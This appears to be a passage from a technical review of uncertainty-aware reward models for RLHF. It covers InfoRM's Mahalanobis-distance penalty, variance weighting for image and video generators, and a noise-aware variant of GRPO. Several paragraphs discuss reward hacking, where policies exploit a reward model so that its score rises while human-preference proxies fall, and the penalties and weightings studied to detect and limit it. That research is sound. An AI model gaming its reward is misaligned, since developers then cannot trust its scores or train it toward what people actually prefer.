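Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do train policies with a penalty on unfamiliarity. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into features z that should contain only what is needed to predict preferences. They calculate the mean m and covariance C of these features for the policy's responses before reinforcement learning, then penalise later responses in proportion to

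(z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the average relative to the typical variation in each direction. A response two standard deviations away along one feature has a squared distance of 4. The formula resembles the uncertainty formula for a Bayesian linear head, but it depends on the responses the policy wrote earlier, not on which comparisons people judged.

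Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers in this space. They also used the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. In GPT-4's comparisons, InfoRM with the distance penalty did better than InfoRM alone. The penalty discourages any large change in these features, including a real improvement, so it works much like a KL penalty in a different space. It allows more freedom in wording than a KL penalty does, which may explain its advantage. Comparing policies that have moved equally far would show whether the penalty also leads to better changes.

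### Giving uncertain images less weight

Image generators provide a test of another way to use the variance. These models start with random noise and remove it in steps. Li and colleagues score the partly finished images with their Gaussian reward model and use the variance to decide how much weight each score gets. As described earlier, they first divide each image's reciprocal standard deviation by the average at that step. The weight is

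base + scale × (amount by which this ratio exceeds 1, up to a limit)

Suppose three images have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. Their ratios are 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43. With a base of 0, only the image with the smallest standard deviation affects training, while a higher base lets all three contribute.

Unlike a variance penalty, this weighting doesn't reward the generator for making images with lower variance, because the weights are fixed when the generator's gradient is computed. An uncertain image contributes less to that gradient, whether its score is high or low.

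Li and colleagues trained three image generators and compared the results with DiNa-LRM, the earlier reward model whose variance depends only on the amount of noise in the image. The table shows each reward model's average accuracy on four sets of human preferences, followed by the generator's score from HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences.

| Generator | Accuracy, DiNa-LRM / Li and colleagues (%) | HPSv2.1 before training | After DiNa-LRM | After variance weighting |
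|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | 71.5 / 73.5 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.338 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 70.2 / 70.7 | 0.282 | 0.299 | 0.329 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 69.9 / 72.2 | 0.292 | 0.310 | 0.335 |

Variance weighting scored best in eight of nine comparisons with four other training methods, across these generators and three automated judges, and came a narrow second in the ninth, on FLUX.1-dev. LPO, one of the other methods, has identical scores on two generators, which looks like a copying error. Li and colleagues also tracked HPSv3, another model of human preferences, during training. The HPSv3 score and the training reward rose together for longer with variance weighting than with DiNa-LRM, where the HPSv3 score began to fall while the training reward kept rising.

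The new reward model's means were also more accurate, so the comparison with DiNa-LRM doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. The gain in HPSv2.1 over DiNa-LRM was largest on Z-Image-Turbo, where the reward model's accuracy had improved by only half a percentage point, which suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. But three generators are too few to establish a pattern, and accuracy on finished pairs may not measure how useful the scores are during training.

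The variance seems to identify unreliable scores, which is a stronger argument for the weighting. The reward model correctly ranked 79.4% of 2,000 image pairs, and 90.1% of the half with the lowest predicted variance. The variance also separated correct from incorrect rankings with an AUROC of 0.69. Li and colleagues note that these pairs appeared in training, so performance on new images could be worse. They would also need to compare the variance with the gap between the two means, since a small gap already indicates a doubtful ranking in any reward model.

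Weighting also changes the size of the training step. A base of 0 removes all feedback from images with below-average reliability, which alone could delay reward hacking. The most informative control would use the same means and give every image the average weight. A second run could shuffle the weights among images at the same step. If the original weights did better than both, the improvement would have to come from giving more weight to the more reliable scores.

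Li and colleagues also applied the method to video, training a generator with 14 billion parameters and raising its total VBench score from 0.809 to 0.836. The best competing method reached 0.825. VBench is a set of automated tests of video quality and how well videos match their prompts. It doesn't rely on Li and colleagues' reward model, but the competing methods also differed in their rewards and training procedures.

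*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a related weighting for language models. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The reward model gives a range for each score, and the method treats its width as a measure of noise. Under a Gaussian assumption, a 95% range 3.92 units wide corresponds to a standard deviation of 1. If the scores in a group have a variance of 1.5 and the average noise variance is 1, only about 0.5 reflects real differences between the responses. The method gives noisier scores less influence on the policy.

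Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so it can turn small, mostly random differences into a strong training signal. Removing the estimated noise makes sense in that case. But if people disagree about a response, its range could be wide even though its average score is well known, and the method would ignore a reliable score.
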